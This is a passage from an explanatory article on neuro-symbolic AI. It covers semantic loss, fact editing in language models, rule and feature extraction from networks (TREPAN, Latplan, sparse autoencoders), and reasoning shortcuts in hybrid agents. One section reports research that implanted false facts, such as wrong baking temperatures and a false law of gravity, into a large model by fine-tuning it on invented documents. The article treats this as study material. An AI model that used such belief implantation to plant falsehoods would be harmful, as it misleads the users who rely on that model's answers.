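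The system also has to recognise problems it wasn't built for. When the question was about remainders, the unbound problem type matched the stored vector for remainders with a score of 1.03. When the question was about whole-number division, which was not among the eight trained types, the score against the same vector was only 0.57. The system does not intervene in the language model when the score is below 0.8, and accuracy on division stayed at about 98%.

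### Turning a rule into a training penalty

A designer can also leave the network's structure alone and penalise it during training whenever its outputs break a rule. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, compare several ways to do this, using a driving task much like the car's. In their example, the network gives a probability of 0.2 that a pedestrian is in view and 0.9 that a light is red. The correct label for the image is "stop". Read the rule as "stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light", because a plain "if" would also allow the car to stop for nothing. If the two concepts are independent, there are four cases:

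| `pedestrian` | `red_light` | Probability | Fits the label "stop"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | yes |
| true | false | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | yes |
| false | true | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | yes |
| false | false | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | no |

The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of the cases that fit. That total is 0.92, so the loss is −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.083. If the network were certain of either concept, the loss would be zero. Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses, to the ordinary error on the labels.

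The penalty doesn't depend on which concept is true in the street. Its slope is 0.8/0.92 ≈ 0.87 for `red_light` and 0.1/0.92 ≈ 0.11 for `pedestrian`, so training raises the first probability about eight times as strongly. It would do the same if the image showed a pedestrian and no traffic light. A concept can become linked to the wrong thing in this way.

Exact computation can take a lot of work because the number of cases doubles with each added concept, so 30 concepts give more than a billion cases. The task is #P-complete, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast on every formula. In practice, programs compile the rule into a circuit that reuses shared parts of the sum, which works well when the rule has a lot of regular structure.

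Fuzzy logic avoids the sum. It treats 0.2 and 0.9 as degrees of truth and replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic. Under the product rule, "A and B" scores a × b, and "A or B" scores a + b − ab. The stopping condition again scores 0.92, but only because each concept appears in it once. If A scores 0.9, then "A and A" scores 0.81, although it means the same as A. An engineer could also write the stopping condition as "a pedestrian, or a red light and no pedestrian", which is logically equivalent but scores 0.2 + 0.72 − 0.144 = 0.776. The probability calculation gives 0.92 for both versions. With fuzzy logic, two engineers who write the same rule differently could therefore train their networks towards different objectives.

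A penalty affects only training. After training, nothing checks the network's concepts and decision against the rule, so on an unfamiliar image it might output `pedestrian` = 0.95 along with a decision to go. Marconato and colleagues note that even a semantic loss of exactly zero on the training images does not rule this out on new ones.

A symbolic layer keeps the rule in the agent and applies it to the network's output. The network outputs only the probabilities of the concepts, and the layer adds up the probabilities of the cases for each decision, here giving 0.92 for "stop" and 0.08 for "go". If the network gives a pedestrian a probability of one, "go" has a probability of exactly zero. However, the agent must run this calculation for every image and store the circuit that performs it. The guarantee also covers only the step from concepts to decision, so if the network fails to detect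 a pedestrian, the layer will apply the rule correctly to the wrong input.

### Changing one fact in a language model

An editor can replace "Lena is a citizen of France" with "Lena is a citizen of Japan" in a knowledge base, and the next query about her head of state will use the new entry. A language model learned its facts from text and has no such entry, so the editor has to change its weights to make it give the new answer.

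Many editing methods first find the layer where the person's name has the most influence on the answer. Let W be a weight matrix there, k the activations it receives at the end of the name, and m the activations that would make the model answer "Japan". The editor looks for a small change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)k − m‖

and adds further terms to protect other facts. Nothing in this formula refers to what follows from the new fact. When Cohen and colleagues introduced the RippleEdits benchmark in 2024 to test for such consequences, methods that changed weights succeeded less than half the time, according to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025). Newer methods have not removed the problem. In a test on 100 edits, *SUIT* (2025) reports that two of them got 21% and 26% of the logical consequences right, against 19% for an older method.

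An edited model can give its new answer even when the sentence is negated. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine methods on edits such as changing an actress's mother tongue from French to English. After edits with MEMIT, a widely used method, a Llama model completed sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with the new answer 98% of the time. When the sentence ended in "is not", it still gave the new answer 69% of the time. That figure varied from 87% on one dataset to 6% on another, and some of the effect may reflect a general weakness of language models with negated sentences. The results of a true-or-false test are harder to dismiss. A Qwen model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 93% of the time, but correctly judged whether the corresponding statement was true only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

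*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation for failures on questions that take two steps, such as "Who is the head of state of the country Lena is a citizen of?" Shi taught three models new facts by fine-tuning, which is further training on sentences that state the facts. The models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time and could already answer 86% to 91% of the second steps. But they got only 30% of the combined questions right when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

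To find out why, Shi looked at the activations at the point where the question finishes describing Lena's country. The model needs a representation of Japan in its middle layers at that point to look up the head of state. Fine-tuning had mostly trained it to produce the word "Japan" near the output, and the middle-layer activations were no closer to Japan than before. When Shi replaced them with the original model's activations on a sentence about Japan, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55% in one model. So the model could still do the second step, looking up the head of state, but the edit had put the fact too near the output for that step to use.

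Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's activations at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena", and e is the original model's activations at the end of "This is about Japan". A second term keeps the activations at the end of the same phrase steady for a few other people. The table gives the share of correct answers on the two-step questions, and then on facts of the same kind about other subjects, which the model knew before the edit.

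| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions, original facts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Two-step questions after fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two-step questions after LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Other subjects after fine-tuning | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Other subjects after LEGIBLE | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The model now combines new facts better than it combined its original ones. But the last row shows that a single edit still corrupts at least a third of the neighbouring facts, which would be unacceptable in a knowledge base.

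Training on a much larger and more varied set of texts can lead a model to apply a new fact more widely. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. They trained one model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained this way usually applied the false fact in such tasks, while models edited with AlphaEdit, a weight-changing method like those described above, mostly did not.

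Some of this success may come from the documents, since the descriptions used to generate them included possible implications of the fact. Shi found a similar effect in a rival method that trains on reasoning examples, which helped only on questions whose answers were already in the training text. However, the tasks in *Believe It or Not* looked very different from the documents, and some of the consequences were remote. For instance, teaching the model a false law of gravity affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

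Slocum and colleagues also tested whether models would abandon the new fact under pressure. Stating the fact in the prompt produced good answers on the indirect tasks, but models often gave it up when another model argued against it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that training models to accept facts from the prompt helped, though they still gave up these facts more readily in arguments than facts learned from training documents. Models usually kept the facts they learned from documents, except when those facts contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text, so its behavior on one test did not predict its behavior on the other.

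## How are symbols got out of a trained network, and how far can they be trusted?

Engineers can extract a symbolic description from almost any trained network. It is much harder to show that the description matches how the network works, and some methods produce a different set of symbols on each run.

### Reading rules off the units

The most direct method is to examine each unit inside the network and list the combinations of inputs that switch it on. Suppose training has changed the car's `go` unit so that its weights are 5 for `green_light`, 2 for `lane_clear` and −4 for `pedestrian`, with a threshold of 4.5. Across the eight possible combinations, the total exceeds 4.5 only when `green_light` is true and `pedestrian` is false, whether or not `lane_clear` is true, so the extracted rule is "`go` if `green_light` and not `pedestrian`". The engineers would learn that training had removed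 their `lane_clear` condition.

A unit with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations to check. The rule also treats the unit as a switch, although its activation is just 0.62 when only the green light is on. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, noted in the mid-1990s that several algorithms assumed units behave like switches and typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. The rule sets are complex partly because of their form. A unit that switches on when any five of its ten inputs are true needs 252 separate "and" rules, although one sentence describes it. And in an ordinary network, unlike one built by KBANN, the units in the middle have no names, so the rules would refer to "hidden unit 12".

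### Copying the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's own program, TREPAN, ignores the units. It feeds examples to the network, records the answers and builds a decision tree that gives the same answers as often as possible. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and each path through it works as a rule. TREPAN builds one as follows:

1. The network labels all the training examples. These labels are the network's answers, which may be wrong. The tree starts as a single node.
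2. TREPAN chooses the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of examples that arrive at the node, and fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network on them. A node with a reach of 0.3 and a fidelity of 0.8 scores 0.06, so it comes before one with a reach of 0.05 and a fidelity of 0.5, which scores 0.025.
3. If fewer than 1,000 examples have reached that node, TREPAN invents more. It picks each feature's value at random, with the frequencies in the training data, while respecting the questions already on the path. The network labels these too.
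4. TREPAN finds the single question that best separates the network's answers. It then tries to improve it by adding conditions, which can give a question such as "Are at least two of these three true?"
5. Each answer to the question leads to a new node. If TREPAN is confident that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the examples there, it leaves the node alone. Otherwise the node waits its turn for step 2.
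6. The program stops when no nodes are waiting or the tree has 15 questions.

The table compares the results with those of C4.5, a standard program at the time for learning trees directly from data. Fidelity is the share of new examples on which TREPAN's tree and the network agreed.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
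| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN has an advantage over C4.5 because it never runs out of examples. Ordinary programs like C4.5 have few left near the bottom of a tree, so they often choose the questions there badly. TREPAN's trees were also small, averaging 9 to 12 questions, while C4.5 needed 155 for the protein-coding task.

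However, TREPAN's invented examples can combine values that never occur together, because it picks the value of each feature separately. This may do little harm with voting records, but a camera image made this way would be random noise. A tree of questions about the brightness of single pixels would also tell a person very little. TREPAN therefore suits networks whose inputs already have useful names, unlike the pixels fed to the car's vision network.

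### What a fidelity figure leaves out

A tree can have high overall fidelity and still agree poorly with the network on the cases an inspector cares about most. In the promoter task, the network was wrong on 9.4% of examples and the tree on 12.4%, and the two disagreed on 14.3%. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them was right whenever they disagreed. The network was therefore wrong and the tree right on about 5.7% of examples, and both were wrong on only 3.7%. This means the tree reproduced about 40% of the network's errors, so an inspector would learn little from it about when the network fails, despite its fidelity of 85.7%. By the same calculation, the tree for the votes in Congress reproduced about 83% of its network's errors.

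A larger tree would usually agree with the network more often but be harder to read. Newer methods face the same trade-off. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published in July 2026, found that short rule sets miss unusual cases and long ones become unreadable. It covers 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025. About 29% of these extract symbols from networks, 26% put symbols into them during training, and 45% build hybrids that use symbols as they run. The studies evaluated their methods in very different ways, and few tested the explanations on people. Craven and Shavlik didn't either, and counted questions and conditions instead. So for most of these methods, we don't know whether people understand the rules, even when the rules agree closely with the network.

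High fidelity also does not guarantee faithfulness, which requires a description to give the actual cause of the behaviour. Suppose the car's network has learned to stop when the vehicle ahead shows its brake lights. In city traffic those lights usually come on at red signals, so "stop if `red_light`" might agree with the network on every test image. At a red signal on an empty road, however, the rule would wrongly predict that the network stops. More varied test images would expose this error, but two systems can agree on every possible input and still reach their answers differently. An investigator has to change values inside the network to tell them apart, as in causal abstraction.

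Engineers can avoid the problem by replacing the network with the tree. The path through the tree is then the actual reason for each decision. On Craven and Shavlik's four tasks, the replacement would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3 percentage points.

### When the description has to be an automaton

An extraction method can only return descriptions in the language its designers chose, and that choice can affect the result. Automaton extraction, for example, applies to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry their activations forward from each item to the next. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe such a network as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each input.

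Their method builds on L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm. The method tests whether the network accepts certain strings, constructs an automaton that fits the results, and then looks for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. To find one, it builds a second automaton by dividing the network's activations into regions and treating each region as a state. If the two automata differ on a string, the method checks whether the network accepts it. If the first automaton is wrong, the method corrects it, and if the second is wrong, the method divides the regions more finely.

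Suppose a network has learned to check whether brackets balance at any depth of nesting. A finite automaton needs a separate state for each depth, so a ten-state automaton extracted from the network must fail on deeply nested strings. Someone reading the automaton might wrongly conclude that the network fails on them too. The network actually keeps a count, which a finite automaton cannot represent for unlimited depths.

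### Latplan and its unstable symbols

Alternatively, a network can make up the symbols itself. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) introduced Latplan, a system that learns to solve puzzles from pictures. It trains on unlabelled pairs of images that show a puzzle before and after a legal move. Given pictures of the start and the goal, Latplan returns a series of pictures leading from one to the other. Asai and Fukunaga tested it on sliding-tile puzzles, the Towers of Hanoi and LightsOut, a game in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours.

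Latplan gets its symbols from an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a string of, say, 100 bits, and the decoder turns the bits back into an image. Training makes the decoded image match the original, so the bits have to record what the picture shows. Latplan then treats each bit as a statement that is true or false. If a move changes 0011 into 0101, the simplest version of the system records an action that requires 0011, makes the second bit true and the third false. An ordinary planning program can search for a chain of such actions without access to the images. Nobody chooses what the bits mean, and they may not match any human concept, so Latplan decodes every step of the plan into a picture that people can follow.

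In *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, Asai and Kajino (2019) found that some of the encoder's bits were unstable. Their probability of being true was near 0.5, so a little noise in the image could flip them. The decoded picture still looked right because the decoder had learned to ignore these bits.

Unstable bits cause trouble for the planner because it treats two different strings as two different states. Suppose the last of four bits is unstable, so that the same arrangement of the puzzle is sometimes 0110 and sometimes 0111. If Latplan has recorded a move only from 0110, a planner that arrives at 0111 can't use it and may report that the puzzle has no solution. With ten unstable bits, one arrangement could be encoded as 1,024 different strings, and the planner might explore the same position under many of them.

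The usual way to train this kind of autoencoder makes the problem worse. Besides the error in the picture, training minimises a penalty on each bit:

q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

Here q is the probability that the bit is true, and ε is a target set by the designer. The standard target is 0.5, which favours bits that are as random as possible. Asai and Kajino found that the original Latplan code had this term with the wrong sign. The error made the bits less random, and they concluded that it was essential to Latplan's early success.

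They made two deliberate changes. After training, they replaced the random choice of each bit with a fixed cut-off, so that identical images always give identical bits. To protect against noise, they also added a penalty for every true bit, so that a bit with nothing to record stays false. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, achieved a similar effect by lowering the target ε to 0.1. The formula then gives these penalties:

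| Probability that the bit is true | Penalty with ε = 0.5 | Penalty with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

The new target penalizes an undecided bit, which the old one did not, and penalizes it more than a bit that is certainly false. A bit becomes true only if that improves the picture enough to outweigh the penalty. Asai and colleagues compare this to the way logic programming treats unproved statements.

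In the 2019 tests, the extra penalty typically made the bits 100 to 1,000 times less variable under noise. For a LightsOut board with 16 lights, an autoencoder with 100 bits available used only 16, the fewest that can distinguish all the positions. Many different 16-bit codes can distinguish them, so this does not show that each bit stands for one light.

Asai and Kajino then gave Latplan 100 puzzles whose images they had blurred with random noise. In this test the system had a complete list of legal moves, so it could fail only because of how it named the positions.

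| Puzzles solved, by number of bits available | 36 bits | 64 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Latplan | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| With the penalty on true bits | 43 | 48 | 33 |

Without noise, both versions solved all 100 puzzles, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the instability. The improvement depended on the strength of the penalty, and a weaker setting solved only 21, 10 and 2 puzzles. When the noise was stray black and white pixels, the penalty raised the score from 48 to 94 with 100 bits but lowered it from 90 to 84 with 36 bits.

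The later study found a smaller benefit. With the most successful search method, the newest version of Latplan solved 256 of 280 clean puzzles under the new target and 248 under the old one. With noise, it solved 238 and 236. Asai and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each target, which may have narrowed the gap. The new target still led to better plans in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With noisy images, 97% of its valid plans were as short as possible, compared with 77% under the old target.

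These experiments also measured how often a plan that was correct in symbols failed in the pictures. On the clean puzzles, the planner found 270 plans, but 14 of them did not correspond to a legal series of moves. All 14 followed from the actions Latplan had learned, so checking only the symbols would not have caught the errors.

### Splitting a language model's activations into features

Researchers now apply a similar idea to language models. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations h at one layer of a model and rebuilds them as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

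h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ are called features, z₁ to zₙ measure how strongly each is present, and b is a constant. Training keeps nearly all the z values at zero. To name a feature, researchers usually have another language model read passages that activate it and write a short description. They then score the description by how well it predicts which other passages activate the feature.

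Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether a model has one true list of features. Such a list might let an inspector check for, say, a disposition to lie. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched features between the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, and counted a matched pair as shared if the two directions were within about 45 degrees. In the small Pythia 160M, the autoencoders shared 42% of their features. In the larger Llama 3 8B, with a list of 131,000 features, they shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

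Some of the features that did not recur were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. Someone who trained only one autoencoder could therefore miss an understandable feature because of the random starting weights.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The earlier study used a different model and a different rule for counting a match, so this result may not be a real improvement on it. More training did not remove the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8%.

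The unstable features mattered less to the model's performance. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the rebuilt activations, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next word. Removing unstable features harmed its predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned word fragments far more often, while stable features tended to respond to phrases and broader groups of meanings.

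Together, however, the unstable features from one run covered nearly the same part of the activation space as those from another. This could happen if the runs described the same region using different directions, much as two surveyors can map the same field using different axes. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the activations there did not determine which directions to choose. Several sets of features can therefore describe the same region of activations equally well, which is a different problem from Latplan's, where a single state had several names.

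Autoencoders with more stable features can capture less of the network's activations. Paulo and Belrose found that an older type of sparse autoencoder shared more of its features across runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried this type on GPT-2, it had almost no unstable features, but it captured only 83% to 86% of the variation in the activations, against 89% for the main type. They largely avoided this loss by building a new autoencoder from the features that recurred across many runs, then training it briefly. An inspector could do the same, but would have to train many autoencoders instead of one.

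Good descriptions cannot replace this kind of test. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights and repeated the experiment, few features were stable, but their descriptions could still score highly. Recurrence is better evidence, although it shows only that the method reliably finds a feature in the activations. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers have to remove or change it and check how that affects the model.

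### Extracting whole programs

A list of features leaves out how the model uses them. A program would include this, but programs are hard to extract. Stan and colleagues note that the number of candidate programs grows explosively, the search usually needs a specially designed language, and turning continuous values into discrete steps may make the result less faithful.

One way to avoid the search is to design the network for extraction. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained a restricted form of transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each of its components can only read and write discrete variables, so a program can convert the trained network directly into Python code. They tested the method on small problems, such as sorting lists, and on some simple language tasks. It does not apply to language models already trained without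 these restrictions.

Even a program that reproduces a network exactly can have misleading variable names. Suppose engineers could turn the car's vision network into source code that compiles back into the same network, number for number. The code would predict every output and every intermediate value, but it might contain a variable called `pedestrian` that responds to the white stripes of a crossing. Because the compiler ignores variable names, the perfect match between the code and the network would not reveal the error.

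## How can an agent obey its rules while its symbols mean the wrong things?

Engineers often train a hybrid agent on correct decisions alone, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. If several sets of beliefs lead to the same decision under the agent's rules, this training does not favour the true set. The network can then learn a reasoning shortcut, like the car that stopped at exactly the right times with its two labels swapped.

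### A mistake that costs nothing until the rules change

Marconato and colleagues describe a similar shortcut in which the car's `red_light` concept comes on for both red lights and pedestrians. If its `pedestrian` concept never comes on, the car still makes no mistakes under the ordinary rule, which is to stop if either concept is true. But an ambulance in an emergency may cross red lights and has to stop only for pedestrians, so if engineers reused the trained network in one, it would fail to stop for them.

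| In view | Beliefs | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Correct in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | go | go | go |
| Red light | `red_light` | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | `red_light` | stop | go | stop |
| Both | `red_light` | stop | go | stop |

The ambulance applies both rules exactly as written, and in an emergency it drives at people. Testing its decisions under the ordinary rule could not have revealed the problem, because all of those decisions are correct.

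The shortcut does harm even if the rules never change. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that it saw a red light. An engineer might also use a verification program to prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true. The proof would succeed, but it would not cover any real pedestrians, because `pedestrian` is never true.

Agents that learn by trial and error have the same problem. Marconato and colleagues discuss an experiment by Elena Umili and others in which an agent has to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. An agent that swaps the two names earns just as much reward. The swap matters only when the agent gets a new task that treats the two objects differently.

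### What the training leaves open

The systems in this research have two parts. A concept extractor f, which is a neural network, turns an image x into concepts c, or into probabilities for them. An inference layer β then applies the rules to c and produces a label y, such as "stop". The training data consist of images with their correct labels, and training adjusts f to maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

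The true concepts do not appear in this formula. Call them g, and let α(g) be the concepts that the extractor reports when the true ones are g. A perfect extractor has α(g) = g. A reasoning shortcut is any other α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g)

holds for every combination g in the training data.

The car's ordinary rule allows 26 shortcuts. Its two concepts have four combinations, three of which lead to "stop". The extractor can report any of those three in place of any other without changing a decision, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible mappings. The fourth combination, with nothing in view, has to map to itself. Only one of the 27 mappings is correct, and even unlimited training images of all four situations would not rule out the others. In general, M combinations that share a label multiply the number of mappings by M^M. With five hazards instead of two, 31 combinations lead to "stop",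 and the number of mappings has 47 digits.

An extractor can also learn a mixture, such as a probability of one half on each of two wrong combinations. For inference layers that add up probabilities, like the symbolic layers used to enforce rules, every such mixture consists of mappings that each fit the labels on their own. So if the count of shortcuts is zero, perfect label predictions guarantee correct concepts. The theorem assumes that each image determines its concepts, each combination of concepts determines one label, and the data are unlimited. Some fuzzy-logic layers do not meet its conditions.

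With limited data, the guarantee is weaker. Marconato and colleagues report a 2023 result by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth for inputs made of k separate parts, such as k handwritten digits, each read by the same network. The result requires that k copies of one digit never give the same label as k copies of another. Adding two digits meets this condition, since 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all have different sums. The concept error is then at most roughly a constant times the label error to the power 1/k. For two digits, a label error of 1% would still allow a concept error on the order of 10%.

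### Four digits and eight readings

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the problem as a puzzle with explicit rules. One of their examples has four network outputs, n0 to n3, which should stand for the digits 0 to 3. Each output must get a different digit, and there are two rules:

n0 + n3 = 3 and n1 + n2 = 3

The only pairs of different digits that add up to 3 are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. Either pair can go to n0 and n3, which leaves the other for n1 and n2. Each pair can go in either order, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 mappings. The last column shows what happens if the designer adds the rule n1 = 1.

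| n0 | n1 | n2 | n3 | Allowed if n1 = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes (intended) |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no |

Two mappings remain. The paper's introduction gives the number as 4, but a worked example in its appendix also gives 2. Four would be right if outputs could share a digit, but then the original rules would have allowed 16 mappings instead of 8. Adding the rule n0 = 0 leaves only the intended mapping.

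One test for shortcuts swaps two digits at a time and checks whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that a rule set without shortcuts always passes this test, but that a rule set with shortcuts can pass too. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say that each output is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The mappings (0,1,2), (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) all obey the rules, but only the first is correct. Swapping two digits in the correct mapping never produces either of the others, so the test would miss both shortcuts.

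### How hard it is to check and repair a rule set

For larger rule sets, a designer needs a program to do the counting. Takemura and colleagues prove three results about how hard this counting can be.

Deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single wrong mapping that obeys all the rules proves that a rule set has a shortcut, and such a mapping is quick to check. But no known method quickly confirms the absence of shortcuts for every rule set. A solver will often find an answer, but designers have to plan for cases where it does not finish.

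Counting the shortcuts exactly is #P-complete, like computing the semantic loss, so a designer with many concepts should expect an estimate. The tool countrss can estimate the number before anyone trains a network, though it assumes that the network extracts the concepts separately. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) released it as part of rsbench, a collection of tasks prone to shortcuts.

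The third result is about removing shortcuts by adding facts, each of which fixes the meaning of one or more outputs. Finding the smallest set of facts from a given list that removes every shortcut is NP-hard, so no known method does this quickly in all cases. In practice, the designer can find one shortcut, add a fact that excludes it, and repeat until none remain. This may use more facts than necessary, and someone has to supply each one.

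Takemura and colleagues tried their programs on eight tasks from rsbench. Each search took about half a second or less, but it was capped at 10,000 mappings and reached that limit on both driving tasks, which have 21 concepts each. To repair one driving task, the program had to add 21 facts, one for each concept, so the designer would have to specify what every concept means. On the other, the repair program failed even after 100 rounds. Each round should fix a new output and there are only 21, so the fault may lie in the implementation. The search used only eight invented examples for each driving task, and a full training set might exclude many of the shortcuts it found.

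### How often the concepts are wrong

A network may not learn a shortcut even when many are possible. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this by training several kinds of system on the rsbench tasks. They scored both labels and concepts with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises false alarms and missed cases. In the digit task, the system adds two handwritten digits, which in training are either both even or both odd. In the shape task, it decides whether images follow the same pattern of shapes and colours. The driving task uses computer-generated street scenes.

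| Label score / concept score | Digits | Shapes | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (probabilities) | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (fuzzy logic) | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model (some concept labels) | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |

DeepProbLog added the digits almost perfectly but recognised them no better than chance, using only about half of the ten available digits. When Bortolotti and colleagues changed the driving rules to allow for emergencies, DeepProbLog's label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks from 0.82 to 0.72.

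The concept bottleneck model had help, including concept labels on about 700 driving examples. It recognised concepts better than the other two systems on every task, but its final layer was too simple to reproduce the more complicated rules, so it often got the final labels wrong.

These results show that shortcuts occur in ordinary training and with more than one kind of logic. But they don't establish how common shortcuts are in practice, because Bortolotti and colleagues chose tasks that allow them. Marconato and colleagues cite many other cases from research benchmarks but say it is hard to tell how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

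### Labelling the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in some of the training images and penalise the network when it gets them wrong. But labels cost money, and in the worst case the engineers would need labelled examples of every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and still use a shortcut on the rest. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about two million combinations.

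A method that needs less labelling uses only a few labelled examples of each concept, called prototypes. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the system assigns the concept whose examples have the closest average. Luca Andolfi and Eleonora Giunchiglia proposed this method to reduce reasoning shortcuts in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025). According to Marconato and colleagues, Andolfi and Giunchiglia showed that one labelled prototype per concept can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does, provided that the concepts form separate clusters. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image of each digit as its prototype. Handwritten digits suit the method because a 3 looks different from a 7. Street scenes are harder, since one image may contain a pedestrian, a red light and several cars.

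Labels also exclude more shortcuts if the engineers choose them well. In the four-digit puzzle, the true values of n0 and n1 are enough to exclude all seven.

### Adding tasks

Engineers can instead train the same extractor on several tasks, so that a wrong concept is more likely to cause a wrong label in at least one of them. Suppose they train the car on both the ordinary and the emergency rule, with a separate switch that indicates an emergency. A red light alone now means "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, and no other situation has that pair of labels. Only a pedestrian alone and a pedestrian with a red light still share both labels. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 mappings, so the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3. All three get `pedestrian` right and can be wrong about the light only when a pedestrian is also in view.

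The added task has to separate the right concepts, and this is easy to misjudge. Marconato and colleagues consider a system that has seen only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. They say that also training it to multiply the digits leaves only the correct mapping, but a system that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 still gets the right sum, 9, and the right product, 20. Training it to tell whether the first digit is larger would exclude this swap. Multiplication is still needed, because a system trained only to add and compare could read 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, and 3 and 2 as 4 and 1. Only the correct mapping remains when the system has to do all three tasks.

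Each new task also needs its own labels, and there may be no natural task that removes the remaining shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues list constructing such tasks as an open problem.

### Redrawing the image

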